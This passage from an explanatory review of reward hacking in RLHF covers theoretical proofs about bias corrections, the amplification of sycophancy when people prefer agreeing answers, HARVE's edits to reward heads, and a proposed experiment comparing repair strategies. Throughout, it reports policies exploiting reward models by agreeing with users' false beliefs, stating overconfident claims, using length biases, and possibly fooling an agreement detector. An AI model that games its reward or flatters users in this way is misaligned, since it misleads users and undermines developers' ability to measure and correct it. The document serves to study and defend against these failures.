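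Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. This is because the outcome also depends on the starting policy. If one policy sometimes makes confident false claims and another never does, the same corrected reward could make the first worse without harming the second, yet the reward model would get the same benchmark score in both cases.

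A study can show that correcting a reward removed one bias without strengthening another by measuring the policies that the original and corrected rewards produce, both for true quality and for features that the correction didn't target. Of 30 published works on correcting reward biases, none reported enough to show this. Twelve reported better policies, but none of those reported all the side effects.

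The researchers also retested a published method for removing length bias. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt on one benchmark, the four leading reward models now scored shorter ones higher, and for three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias.

The training experiment changed the reward with a penalty and added no preference data, but the proof covers any correction that makes a reward model rely less on one feature, so it also applies to retraining on targeted pairs. It is also a reason for caution about evolving penalties, since each one is such a correction. A language model reading the replies can easily spot that most of them start with "Okay", but it may miss overconfidence unless it knows the right answers.

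### When people's preferences contain the bias

In the cases so far, the reward model was wrong about what people prefer. A reward model that learns a preference correctly can still cause trouble, because optimisation exaggerates that preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this problem in cases where a user states a false belief and an answer can either agree with the user or correct the mistake.

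If people choose the agreeing answer with probability *p*, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a reward advantage of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). In the ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, the odds of agreeing are the starting odds multiplied by

(*p* / (1 − *p*))^*s*,

where *s* is the strength of optimisation. This simple version assumes that all agreeing answers earn the same reward, and all correcting answers too.

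Suppose the starting policy agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and people choose the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. With an optimisation strength of *s* = 1, the policy ends up agreeing 27% of the time. With *s* = 5, it agrees 65% of the time. If people chose the agreeing answer in only 40% of comparisons, *s* = 5 would reduce agreement to 3%. Sycophancy therefore grows when people choose the agreeing answer more than half the time and shrinks when they choose it less than half the time, and stronger optimisation makes the change larger.

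When rewards vary among the agreeing answers and among the correcting answers, the advantage has to be averaged over pairs containing one of each, and this average can differ from the preference in most pairs. If people choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average advantage favours correction. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can shift the result back towards agreement.

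To see how common the problem is, the researchers wrote prompts that stated false beliefs, then generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest.

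With more comparisons from the same people, a reward model would only learn their preference for agreement more precisely. Better data could help, but it would need different judgments, for example from annotators who know the facts and are told to put accuracy first. A language model could generate pairs of answers for them to judge, one agreeing with the user and one correcting the user. Shapira and colleagues instead derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level. They did not test this penalty, and it relies on an agreement detector that a policy might also learn to fool.

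### Editing the reward model directly

Contrasting pairs can also repair a reward model without retraining. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses them to edit the reward head, the last step of an ordinary reward model. The earlier steps turn an answer into a list of numbers, *h*. The head multiplies each number by its matching weight in a second list, *w*, and adds the results to get the reward, *w* · *h*.

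HARVE starts with pairs of a good answer and a "hacked" one that contains a particular flaw. For each kind of flaw, it takes the pairs in which the reward model wrongly prefers the hacked answer and averages the change in *h* from the good answer to the hacked one. The result is a direction that stands for the flaw. HARVE then subtracts the part of *w* that points along the flaw directions:

new *w* = *w* − *a* × (part of *w* along the flaw directions).

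For example, if *w* is (3, 4) and the only flaw direction is (1, 0), setting *a* to 1 gives new weights of (0, 4), and the flaw no longer affects the reward. Setting *a* to 1.25 gives (−0.75, 4), and the flaw lowers the reward. The researchers chose *a* separately for each of eight reward models, and every value was above 1, so the edited models penalise these directions instead of ignoring them.

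The pairs come from RewardHackBench, a benchmark the same team built. For its legal and policy questions, lawyers wrote or revised the good answers, and GPT-5 mini rewrote each one to add a single flaw while keeping its length and structure. HARVE used a fifth of these pairs and targeted the three or four kinds of flaw that each reward model handled worst.

On new examples of the targeted flaws, the eight reward models preferred the good answer an average of 62% of the time before the edit and 86% after it. Fine-tuning on the same pairs mixed with ordinary preference data reached 70%. The paper's summary gives a gain of 21.1 percentage points, slightly less than these results imply. It also reports that all eight models improved on the flaws that HARVE didn't target, but its detailed results show that three got slightly worse.

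Liu and colleagues tested the edited reward models only on fixed pairs. They didn't use them to train policies or to pick the best of several answers, so the edit could have the same side effects as other corrections. It also works only if developers have access to the reward model's internals and already have examples of the flaw. But it is easy enough to repeat whenever a policy learns a new exploit.

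### The reply on behalf of data

Supporters of better data can object that Baldo and colleagues compared one round of repair with penalties that changed throughout training. A fairer comparison would update the data throughout training too. Gao and colleagues derived what repeated repair could achieve. If developers split the distance *d* into *k* equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the gain from reinforcement learning becomes

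*d* × (α − β ln *d* + β ln *k*).

If α is 1 and β is 0.5, a single run over a distance of 8 ends with quality 0.3 points below where it started. Four stages of distance 2 raise quality by a total of 5.2 points, because each stage stops before the reward model's errors start to lower it. The formula assumes that every new reward model is as reliable as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test these assumptions, and they expected the formula to fail once the stages became too short. Ackermann and colleagues got poor results from retraining on synthetic labels, so a new reward model can also be worse than the old one.

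Better data can be useful even if the policy eventually hacks the reward. In the best-of-N formula, halving β doubles the height of the quality peak and moves it twice as far from the initial policy. A developer who stops near the peak would get a better policy, although quality would still fall if optimisation continued. The developer would need a measure of quality other than the reward to know when to stop.

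In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that as the process continues, policies, generators and evaluators may adapt to one another while performance on independent measures stalls or declines. If one language model finds the exploits, writes the new pairs and judges the results, it will miss the same problems at all three steps.

### An experiment that could decide

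A decisive experiment would start several reinforcement learning runs from the same policy and reward model. The first run would leave the reward model unrepaired, and the second would repair it once. In the third, the developers would collect new exploits at regular intervals, edit the policy's own answers to remove or add only the exploit, and update the reward model. The fourth would add the same number of ordinary on-policy pairs at the same intervals, to test whether fresh data works as well as targeted edits. The fifth would use evolving penalties, and the sixth would combine them with the repeated edits. Every run with repairs would get the same budget for human labels and computation.

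The runs would have to continue well past the point where quality falls when the preference data isn't repaired. People would compare the policies' outputs at regular intervals, without knowing which run each answer came from. Researchers would also track untargeted features, including stated confidence, sycophancy and length. They would repeat the experiment with different starting policies.

The case for better data would be much stronger if each round of edits raised peak quality and delayed the decline more than ordinary new pairs did. If one exploit replaced another and quality kept peaking at about the same level and distance from the starting model, developers would do better to spend the money on monitoring and penalties during training.
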